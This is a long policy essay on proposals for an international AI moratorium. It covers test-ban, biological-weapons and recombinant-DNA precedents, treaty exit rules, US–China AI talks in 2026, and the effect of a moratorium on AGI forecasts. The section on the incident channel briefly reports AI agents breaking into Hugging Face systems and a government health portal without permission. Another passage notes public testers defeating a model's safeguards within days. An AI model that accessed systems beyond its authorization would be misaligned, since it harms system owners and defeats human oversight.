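Inspections might not have been enough. UN inspectors had wide powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, yet Coe and Vaynman report that it hid most of its biological programme for years. Investigators discovered it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

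The ban on biological weapons is the closest precedent for MIRI's proposed ban on AI research. In both fields, a small laboratory can do the forbidden work, legitimate research looks much like it, and little is visible from outside. The comparison is much weaker for frontier training, which needs large data centres. The incentive to cheat also differs, because a biological weapon earns no money and is hard to use without harming one's own side, whereas better AI would be useful every day.

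### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would combine bacterial DNA with genes from viruses, including some that cause cancer in animals.

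No government enforced the July 1974 request to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments, and no inspectors checked compliance, but no one is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most experiments under safety measures that matched the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the researchers it funded in June 1976. The request delayed many experiments by about seven months and some by nearly two years.

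The recombinant DNA moratorium was easier to keep than an AI moratorium would be. The scientists who proposed it were leaders in the field, few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public money. There was not yet an industry to protect, but that changed quickly. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were competing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified as safe. The call for a six-month AI pause in 2023 resembled Berg's letter, but it came after companies had begun to compete, and no leading developer announced a pause in response.

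### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Technology | Commercial value | Speed of change | Ease of copying | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Very low | New designs take years | Hard, because weapons need rare materials | Explosions in the air, but not all small ones underground |
| Nuclear missiles | Low | Years | Hard, because they need specialised factories | Factories, silos and test flights |
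| Biological weapons | None, but similar equipment makes medicines | Years | Easy once someone has the microbe and the skill | Very little |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Low at first, then high within a few years | Months | Easy for a trained laboratory | Very little |
| Frontier AI | Very high | The compute needed falls about threefold a year | Easy for models and algorithms, hard for chips | Large data centres, but not what their chips compute |

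Frontier AI combines features that made several earlier technologies hard to control. The most important may be its commercial value. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit the military uses of a technology without losing its civilian uses. The interwar powers could have made air forces easier to control by banning civilian aircraft, but nobody wanted to give up civil aviation. A hardwired pause is meant to avoid this problem by letting companies go on using existing models.

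Baker is cautiously optimistic. He finds that the strongest verification systems for missile limits, test bans and the ban on new nuclear states have had no known major failures. But each replaced a weaker system, and some of those failed badly. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally checked only the sites that countries declared, and the negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in buildings next to some of the declared sites, and the world found out only after the Gulf War.

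The IAEA then gained wider powers, but each country had to accept them separately, and many still had not when Baker wrote. He concludes that governments should set up a limited system for AI early, with powers they can expand without a new treaty, and develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets. If they do both, he thinks the remaining difficulties would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control.

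That conclusion may be too hopeful, because Baker compares the difficulties one at a time. Governments may have accepted the cost of inspections in one treaty and the risk to secrets in another, but under an AI agreement they would have to accept all the difficulties at once. The good record also rests on few serious attempts to cheat. Baker himself notes important differences between nuclear and AI verification. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, while training an AI model leaves nothing similar. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to verify what software was doing. On the other hand, AI chips come from fewer suppliers than uranium does.

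The IAEA's inspection timetable would be especially hard to copy for AI. The agency inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn it into a bomb. Critics say these intervals have become too long because enrichment is now faster. With AI, the safe interval could halve in about two years. The IAEA also aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the theft of the most sensitive material, compared with the 32% that would be just enough to deter cheating at the start of Gan's main example.

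### How agreements end

Finke examined the exit rules of eight treaties on weapons and the environment. None includes conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most of the rules cover countries that want to leave before then. Of the four cases above, only the recombinant DNA moratorium ended because the people who had called for it decided they could manage the risk.

| Exit rule | Example | Likely effect on an AI moratorium |
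|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | New START lasted ten years and allowed an extension of up to five | Ends on schedule unless the parties renew it |
| Withdrawal clause | The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years | Could end at any time after a notice period |
| Technical test | No example among the treaties; the meeting at Asilomar comes closest | Could end too early if the test is weak, or never if it is too hard |
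| Vote | The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a first term of 25 years, and its members then extended it indefinitely | Depends on whether the parties vote to continue or to stop |
| No exit rule | The UN Charter | Formally permanent, but a country might leave anyway |

A fixed end date limits how long a moratorium can last without a new decision, but cooperation may break down sooner, as it does in Gan's main example. The rush of tests before the 1958 moratorium suggests that AI companies that knew when a halt would begin would start as many large training runs as they could beforehand, and they might prepare for another rush as its end approached.

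A withdrawal clause lets a country leave a treaty legally instead of cheating. Most of the arms treaties in Finke's survey allow withdrawal if "extraordinary events" have put the country's supreme interests at risk, and the country largely decides for itself whether they have. Finke recommends four months' notice for AI because the fastest-built frontier data centre took that long to construct. MIRI's draft requires twelve months. In Gan's example, a government begins to prefer a race after 18.9 months. If it gave notice then, the moratorium would last about 23 months under Finke's rule and about 31 under MIRI's, assuming the government kept complying during the notice period. The notice would also give its rival more time to prepare. Other governments may also dispute a withdrawal, and many still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as valid.

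Finke would include a withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave the clause out.

Governments could make ending a moratorium depend on a technical test, such as requiring developers to build a capable model that skilled testers cannot provoke into harmful answers. Finke describes a system that held up fairly well during 3,000 hours of paid testing. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people found ways to defeat every safeguard within five days. A moratorium might have ended too soon if it relied on the paid test alone, but it might last indefinitely if governments required a perfect result in public.

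Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents or misuse before ending the moratorium. But Finke warns that someone who wanted to prolong it could cause incidents deliberately. A quiet period with today's models would also be weak evidence that more powerful ones are safe. If a council of experts decided, it could consider more evidence, but governments might not accept its view of how much risk is tolerable.

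If the parties vote on whether to continue a moratorium, its length depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two governments review the moratorium every year, and each independently has a 30% chance of wanting to end it. If both must agree to continue, the moratorium has a 49% chance of surviving one review and a 12% chance of surviving three. If both must agree to stop, the chances are 91% and 75%. Finke's five-year proposal would lapse if the parties could not agree, which makes it easier to sign but probably shorter. A moratorium that stayed in force until everyone agreed to end it would probably last longer on paper, but a government that could not legally leave would have more reason to cheat.

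## What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had agreed to stop or slow AI development, so the exit rules of a moratorium were still hypothetical. The two governments had promised to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and several American companies had made voluntary safety promises.

| Date | Statement or agreement | What it commits anyone to | Legally binding? | Verification |
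|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Call for a prohibition on superintelligence | Nothing; the signatories ask governments to act | No | None |
| 12 September 2026 | Essay by Anthropic's chief executive, with replies | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators | No | The evaluators, but they have no limit on development to check |
| 21 September 2026 | Declaration by 22 countries at the United Nations | The principle that AI must stay under human control | No | None announced |
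| 25 September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks, and a way to report AI incidents | No | None announced |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards | No | Auditors, but no penalty for failing |
| November 2026 | Understanding between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions | No | None announced |

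### How the talks began

The 2025 call for a prohibition drew support from people who rarely agree. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) names former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their support showed that the idea had broad appeal, but all three had left government, so it did not show that any government was close to adopting a prohibition.

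American and Chinese officials had already tried to discuss the dangers of AI in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side chose to "play for geopolitical advantage".

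The two countries still reached one agreement that November, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Official talks then stopped. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found little interest. The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from wide release. Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart the talks.

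### Three weeks in September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI both backed him, according to *Trump rejects AI giants' warnings of existential threat* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet RT reprinted by nuclear-news. The companies' immediate promises were much smaller. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match this. Evaluators with good access might notice a dangerous training run, but neither promise limited what the companies could train.

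Amodei also wanted Washington to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and to crack down on chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that Chinese state media denounced the slowdown as a ploy to hold China back. The suspicion is understandable, since China has an estimated one-seventh of America's computing power and the same proposal would have cut its supply further. The FBI and the National Security Agency had added to the distrust on 8 September by accusing Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors. China's commerce ministry defended distillation as normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

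Trump rejected the slowdown the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His AI adviser, David Sacks, told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without "anyone else's permission". He also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting as though the government had to suspend antitrust law to let them form a cartel.

World leaders took up the subject at the UN General Assembly a week later. Aguirre (2026) describes the main events in *Statement*. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted their declaration on human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging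 Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Common tests would be useful in a slowdown, because governments would need a way to decide which models are too capable, but companies could adopt the tests without slowing down.

Xi was in Washington that same week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government announced after the summit. The White House called the new talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is mostly in wording, because Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence". Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The quoted passages don't mention limits on AI, inspections or penalties.

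Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, says people may remember the summit as a "fatal blunder" that put ceremony before action. That criticism is fair when the summit is judged by what a moratorium needs. But the Hindustan Times article had predicted little beyond parallel statements of concern, so an incident channel was slightly more than observers expected.

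Before the channel can be used, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had done this to Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The channel could reduce misunderstandings, but it could not reveal a covert project, because each side would be reporting its own companies' failures.

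Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence four days after the summit. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit. Steinbock (2026) writes in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that the companies promised strong internal controls, independent audits, board supervision, and attention to cybersecurity and biosecurity. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Steinbock objects that it has no effective means of enforcement and asks who will police the companies. The audits might give outsiders useful practice in examining AI companies, but they would do little to reassure the Chinese government, which is not a party to the accord.

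### The November exchange

The two governments had said that their next exchange would be in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the United States had "begun that important work" by establishing the dialogue. Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, published his remarks on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still setting up the incident channel, and the remarks Sputnik quotes do not mention a completed round of talks.

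Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Asian and Pacific leaders held a summit on 18 and 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The agreement he describes is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But this is Bessent's account of a conversation, and it does not define a major action. Compliance would also be very hard to check, since an outside observer usually cannot tell whether a person or a program gave an order.

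The understanding concerns military use of AI, and competition to build AI continued. UA.News' *Trump and Xi agreed on human role in military AI decisions* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips the same week, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

### What each side wants

Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. He argues that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. He proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries that do the same. The coalition would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He says more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada are calling for binding limits, up to a ban.

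Miotti argues that governments could monitor such a ban, noting that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Satellites are much less useful for monitoring small or hidden sites. Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor, so he wants governments to act soon.

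The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, asks for measures that a country could adopt without waiting for a treaty. They include licensing AI developers, making executives criminally liable, halting recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), and excluding companies that fail basic safety requirements.

The leading companies say they would slow down if everyone else did. According to Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Anthropic reasons that a company that slowed down alone would give up its lead without stopping China. Altman thinks an agreement between the two governments would be easy to write, "like a one-page document". A page might be enough to state the principle, but MIRI's draft has fifteen articles. Sacks is right that a company may hold back a dangerous model on its own, but his reply does not address the companies' main worry, which is what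 their rivals would do next.

The American administration's main reason for refusing is that the United States is ahead and wants to stay ahead. Bessent adds that the lead is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models, which he says people already use in cyberattacks. The administration is refusing even though it has power over companies. Miotti reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it, and Anthropic had to disable both models.

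Some American think tanks support talks but oppose limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours crisis channels and discussions of military AI because they would not constrain American development. It warns that enforceable limits would let other countries catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy claims that Beijing wants AI arms control because it plans to cheat while American companies obey the law.

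That claim is hard to reconcile with China's behaviour. Its delegates in Geneva showed little interest in limits, and Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". The Council on Foreign Relations describes Beijing as sceptical of arms control, partly because Chinese leaders believe it weakened the Soviet Union. China might welcome an agreement that slowed only the United States, but no American government would sign one.

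China says it supports human control of AI and opposes American restrictions. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) quotes Xi saying in July that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same remarks he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing sees American export controls. China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization and backs two UN initiatives, so it wants to help write the rules.

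There is some evidence that China takes the risks more seriously than it did in 2024. According to the research group Concordia AI, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results alongside any release over the past year. Center thinks that China's leaders now speak more openly about risk, but he also sees a temptation for them to let Chinese companies keep selling their models around the world while Americans argue about whether their own are safe.

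Both governments also lack an office that could carry out a detailed agreement. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in AI policy and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order began a process for evaluating cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. The Asia Society expects talks to take at least one to two years and does not expect them to end in a single arms-control treaty.

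Many countries outside this rivalry want an international AI agency. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed the idea, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union jointly deny market access to companies that do not submit to safety tests and audits. They want these countries to agree on red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

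The threat could change how companies test the models they sell, because few would want to lose so many customers. It would have less effect on models companies use internally. A developer could follow the rules for every product it exports and still use an untested model to speed up its own research, which is the use that most worries the Future of Life Institute.

Campaigners also say that the public is on their side. After the American midterm elections in November, the Future of Life Institute declared that the "pro-human movement is winning". Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that polls show ordinary Americans recognise loss of control as a real danger, but he gave no figures or question wording in that remark. People who believe in the danger may not support a halt, and they might answer differently if a question mentioned falling behind China.

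### Why negotiators doubt there will be a treaty

Harris and his brother Edouard founded Gladstone AI, which in March 2024 published an assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the US government had commissioned. Their October 2026 analysis, "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty", takes its title from its main finding and is based on interviews with leading negotiators.

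Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Harris had sounded more hopeful in July. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quotes him as saying then that a treaty with China would have to be "on the table". The two remarks are compatible, since a treaty can be desirable and still have too few votes.

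Arms control in general was also doing badly. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) notes that nothing had replaced New START. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document, and negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft. The association adds that AI does not suit traditional treaties, which limit things that states can define and count. AI may matter most through its effects on other systems, such as those that control nuclear weapons. Chips suit traditional treaties better because governments can count them.

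The Senate is an obstacle to a formal treaty, but some international agreements don't need its consent. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took effect this way, and Trump abandoned it in 2018 without the Senate's approval. An AI deal made the same way could start quickly, but Beijing would know that the next president might drop it, and would have less reason to give up anything that is hard to rebuild.

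### A deal after a disaster

The Harris brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate with each other directly once an AI system has caused a catastrophe, which Shapira calls an "AI Chernobyl". Jeremie Harris gives the example of a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He thinks Trump would then go straight to Xi, and that Washington would first demand proof that China had stopped too. In his view, the technology to prove this with confidence does not yet exist. The brothers therefore want the United States to prepare its means of enforcement now, so that a deal made in a hurry would hold.

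People with different views also think a crisis may have to come first. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected no concrete joint steps from the September summit and said they might need "some accident or crisis". The Council on Foreign Relations points to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. It says nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing substantive before the crisis, but within nine months the two countries had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty and an agreement to set up a hotline. The council thinks China doubts arms control partly because it never went through a comparable crisis.

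Before the Cuban missile crisis gave them a reason to agree on a test ban, the two superpowers had already stopped nuclear tests for 34 months from 1958 and spent years negotiating over inspections. Even then, they banned only the tests that each could detect on its own. Presidents negotiating after an AI disaster would probably face a similar limit. They could agree to switch off known data centres and close chip plants, because inspectors can check both today. They would struggle to agree on anything that let people keep using AI, since that requires verification methods still in development.

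A disaster could also make agreement harder. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, the affected country might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA interviewed, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government would have to make that distinction within hours, perhaps with incomplete evidence. The incident channel could help if both sides had tested it and believed what they heard through it.

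AI that could kill two million people might also be good at AI research, so a pause that began at that point would leave less time to respond to cheating than an earlier one.

Before Gladstone published its analysis, advocates of a treaty had already objected to waiting for a disaster. In September, Miotti (2026) wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He accepts that the US government has little interest in international cooperation, but replies that people once said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. That precedent only partly supports his case, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would have to restrain the two leading AI powers most of all.

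Scher had doubts about verification and political will, but he thought MIRI's proposal was worth pursuing because governments have accepted intrusive controls on dangerous technology before. The Center for Humane Technology says a coordinated slowdown needs a way to verify that everyone is following the same rules.

Gladstone and the treaty advocates therefore want some of the same work done, whatever they think of the Senate. If the United States and China already had a draft text and tested inspection methods, they could use them in ordinary negotiations or in the week after a catastrophe. The official programme in November 2026 was narrower. Bessent spoke of sharing ways to test models and warning each other about incidents, but did not mention checking whether either country had stopped training models.

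## How a moratorium would change forecasts of AGI

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive has to decide how to account for a possible moratorium. Forecasters can assume that governments won't agree to one and predict how fast the technology could advance, or they can estimate how likely a moratorium is and move the date back accordingly. Both approaches are reasonable, but few forecasters have made clear which one they use.

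### What the main forecasts assume

In August 2026, AI Futures Project specified that its forecast dates assume AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it down. The team admits this had been unclear. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had hardly thought about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They left slowdowns out because they think a technical forecast is more informative than one that also guesses how likely various slowdowns are.

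One of the forecasters' methods predicts when companies will have an automated coder, meaning AI so capable that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI already makes engineers twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast. He expects the gain (the speed-up minus 1) to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The calculation, which makes no allowance for a law or a treaty, points to the spring of 2028.

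An automated coder would not yet be AGI, which the team defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their estimates of whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median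 year is 2047.

The institute's post states no assumption about restraint, so panelists should in principle have allowed for a moratorium, but it is unclear whether they did. The few specialists at AI Futures Project had different ideas of what they were forecasting, and the several hundred panelists probably did too.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has many questions about AI milestones. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed an expected date of April 2028 for "AIs program programs that can program AIs" and an expected gap of 32 months between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence. The titles of these questions don't include any assumption about policy. Because Metaculus scores predictions against what happens, a user who expects a moratorium has a reason to choose a later date.

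The largest survey of AI researchers includes a condition, but it is ambiguous. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, "if science continues undisrupted". In an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), respondents had to assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Such conditions clearly exclude a nuclear war. A moratorium is harder to classify, because most science would continue and the moratorium's supporters would not consider it negative.

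| Forecast | Event | Estimate | Assumption about restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, according to one of three forecasters | No slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; median 2050 if it happens | None stated |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | AI can write programs that create AI | April 2028 | None in the title |
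| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |

### Comparing the dates

Forecasters who agree about the technology might still give dates as far apart as 2030 and 2050, because they disagree about politics or are forecasting different events.

The institute's median of 2050 applies only if the panel eventually agrees that AGI exists. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the panel will agree gives a rough overall probability of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability would reach 50% only around 2057.

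Expectations of political restraint probably explain little of the gap between the early and late forecasts. Suppose every panelist gave a 15% chance to a moratorium that would delay AGI until after 2039. Their 20% chance of AGI by 2039 would then imply about a 24% chance without a moratorium (0.20 / 0.85). To agree with someone who gives an 80% chance by 2039 without a moratorium, they would have to think the moratorium 75% likely. The direct forecasts of an agreement, described below, are far lower than 75%.

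Differences in wording can matter much more. The AI Impacts researchers also gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. That is 69 years later than their date for machines that outperform humans at every task, although the two events sound similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this sensitivity to wording as a known weakness of expert surveys. It adds that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

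Forecasts also depend heavily on technical assumptions. AI Futures Project's earlier model had 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing just one of them could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, a shift twice as long as the pause that the hardwired plan aims for. METR, which measures AI capabilities, was criticising the model's dependence on whether the length of tasks that AI can complete will grow faster than exponentially. AI Futures Project has since added two methods that depend less on this, and all three now give similar dates.

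Before adjusting a forecast for a moratorium, forecasters need to establish what it assumes about restraint. AI Futures Project's dates can be adjusted in this way, but the panel's dates may already include such an adjustment, and applying it again would count the same risk twice.

AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that AI is developed "as fast as is technically feasible", which is a stronger assumption than that there will be no moratorium. Governments could slow AI without a treaty, for instance through domestic rules, and companies could hold back on their own. A forecast that assumes only that there will be no moratorium should therefore be somewhat later than AI Futures Project's.

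### Adding the chance of a deal

To account for a moratorium, a forecaster needs to estimate the probability of AGI with and without one, the chance that governments agree to one, and the chance that it holds. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 if there is no deal. Let d be the chance of a deal and h the chance that a deal holds once governments have made it. If it holds, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2032, since there may still be a covert project. If it fails early, the chance is 50%, a little below 60% because the deal cost developers some time. The overall probability is:

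P = (1 − d) × 60% + d × [h × 5% + (1 − h) × 50%]

If a deal has a 15% chance of being reached and even odds of holding, the forecast is 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 27.5% = 55.1%, about five percentage points lower than if no deal were possible.

| | Half of deals hold | Nine in ten deals hold |
|---|---|---|
| 15% chance of a deal | 55.1% | 52.4% |
| 30% chance of a deal | 50.3% | 44.9% |

Verification can make a deal last by deterring cheating and reassuring each side about the other. In this example, raising the share of deals that hold from 50% to 90% lowers the forecast by only 2.7 points, because there is an 85% chance that no deal exists. Even if every deal held, the forecast would still be 51.8%.

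Verification can also make governments more willing to sign, since each has less reason to fear that it alone will comply. Doubling the chance of a deal lowers the forecast by 4.9 points even if deals are no more durable. If better verification both doubles the chance of a deal and makes deals more durable, the forecast falls by 10.3 points. This is more than the two separate effects combined because the extra deals are also more durable.

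Stricter inspections could instead make governments less willing to agree, since inspectors may learn secrets. The total reduction in the chance of AGI by 2032, from 60%, is d × (10% + 45% × h), where d is the chance of a deal. If inspections raised h from 50% to 90% but cut d from 15% to below about 9.7%, AGI by 2032 would become more likely. A less thorough system could therefore delay AGI more if both governments were more likely to accept it.

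The formula also leaves out why governments might sign. They are more likely to agree to a moratorium if AGI looks close, so the cases with a deal may be the ones in which AGI would otherwise have come soonest. Suppose that in those cases AGI would have had an 80% chance of arriving by 2032 without the deal. The forecast if no deal were possible would then be 63% (0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 80%), and the possibility of a deal would lower it by eight points instead of five.

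A deal signed in 2031 could do little to prevent AGI by 2032, so d should include only deals that come early enough.

A long moratorium can also delay the average forecast date for AGI much more than the median date, so the median alone can understate its effect. Suppose that without a deal the median is 2030 and the probability that AGI has arrived rises by five points a year around then. A 7.5% chance of a deal would move the median back by about ten months, whether the deal would hold for ten years or thirty, because AGI would arrive well after the median in either case. The average delay, however, would be nine months with a ten-year deal and more than two years with a thirty-year deal.

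### Why the delay can differ from the length of a pause

A five-year pause could delay AGI by more or less than five years. Suppose developers need R more years of development to reach AGI when a pause of L years begins, and R′ more years when it ends. The pause then delays AGI by L + R′ − R years.

| Situation after a five-year pause | Years left before it (R) | Years needed after it (R′) | Delay |
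|---|---|---|---|
| Developers resume where they stopped | 4 | 4 | 5 years |
| Chips and ideas have accumulated | 4 | 1 | 2 years |
| Investment, staff and experience are gone | 4 | 6 | 7 years |

Developers would restart faster if chip makers had kept producing and researchers had kept finding better methods. They would restart more slowly if investors had moved their money elsewhere, experienced teams had broken up, and years without large experiments had left researchers unsure which new methods work at scale.

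A pause would be unlikely to bring AGI forward. If chip production were unaffected, developers in a world without the pause would have the same chips in any given year, plus what they had learned from training models in the meantime. AGI could arrive earlier only if the agreement led to more chips or better ideas than a race would have produced. Plan A, AI Futures Project's scenario, calls for an enormous build-up of compute, but superintelligence still arrives ten years later than it would have without the deal. The delay is longer than the five-year pause because governments also hold back development in the years before it.

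The design of a moratorium affects how quickly AI development could resume afterwards. A simple freeze on the size of training runs would let both chips and ideas accumulate. MIRI's draft would ban most of the research and could limit chip production, so far less of either would accumulate. A hardwired pause would gradually remove the chips that can train models, and developers would have to wait for new ones before they could resume at full scale.

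Evidence from other technologies is thin. AI Impacts examined whether other technologies show an "overhang", meaning unused potential that allows sudden progress once an obstacle disappears, and concluded that they do not. One reader objected that AI might be an exception. The reader argued that the bottleneck in many fields is research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas computing power would keep getting cheaper even if nobody trained frontier models. This objection is strong if a pause leaves chip production alone, but much weaker if it closes or converts the factories.

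The rush of nuclear tests after the 1958–61 moratorium somewhat supports the reader's worry, but the number of tests does not measure technical progress.

Ideas accumulated during a pause would probably not take effect all at once either. In August 2026, AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to reflect that developers must train an AI model before they benefit from better software. The change made very fast progress less likely in its simulations. After a pause, a company might have a long list of promising methods but would still need time to train models with them.

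The new version of the model can also estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A forecaster could run it with and without a compute limit and use the results in place of the 5% and 50% assumed above. Both runs would depend on the same technical assumptions, so the difference between them might be more reliable than either result.

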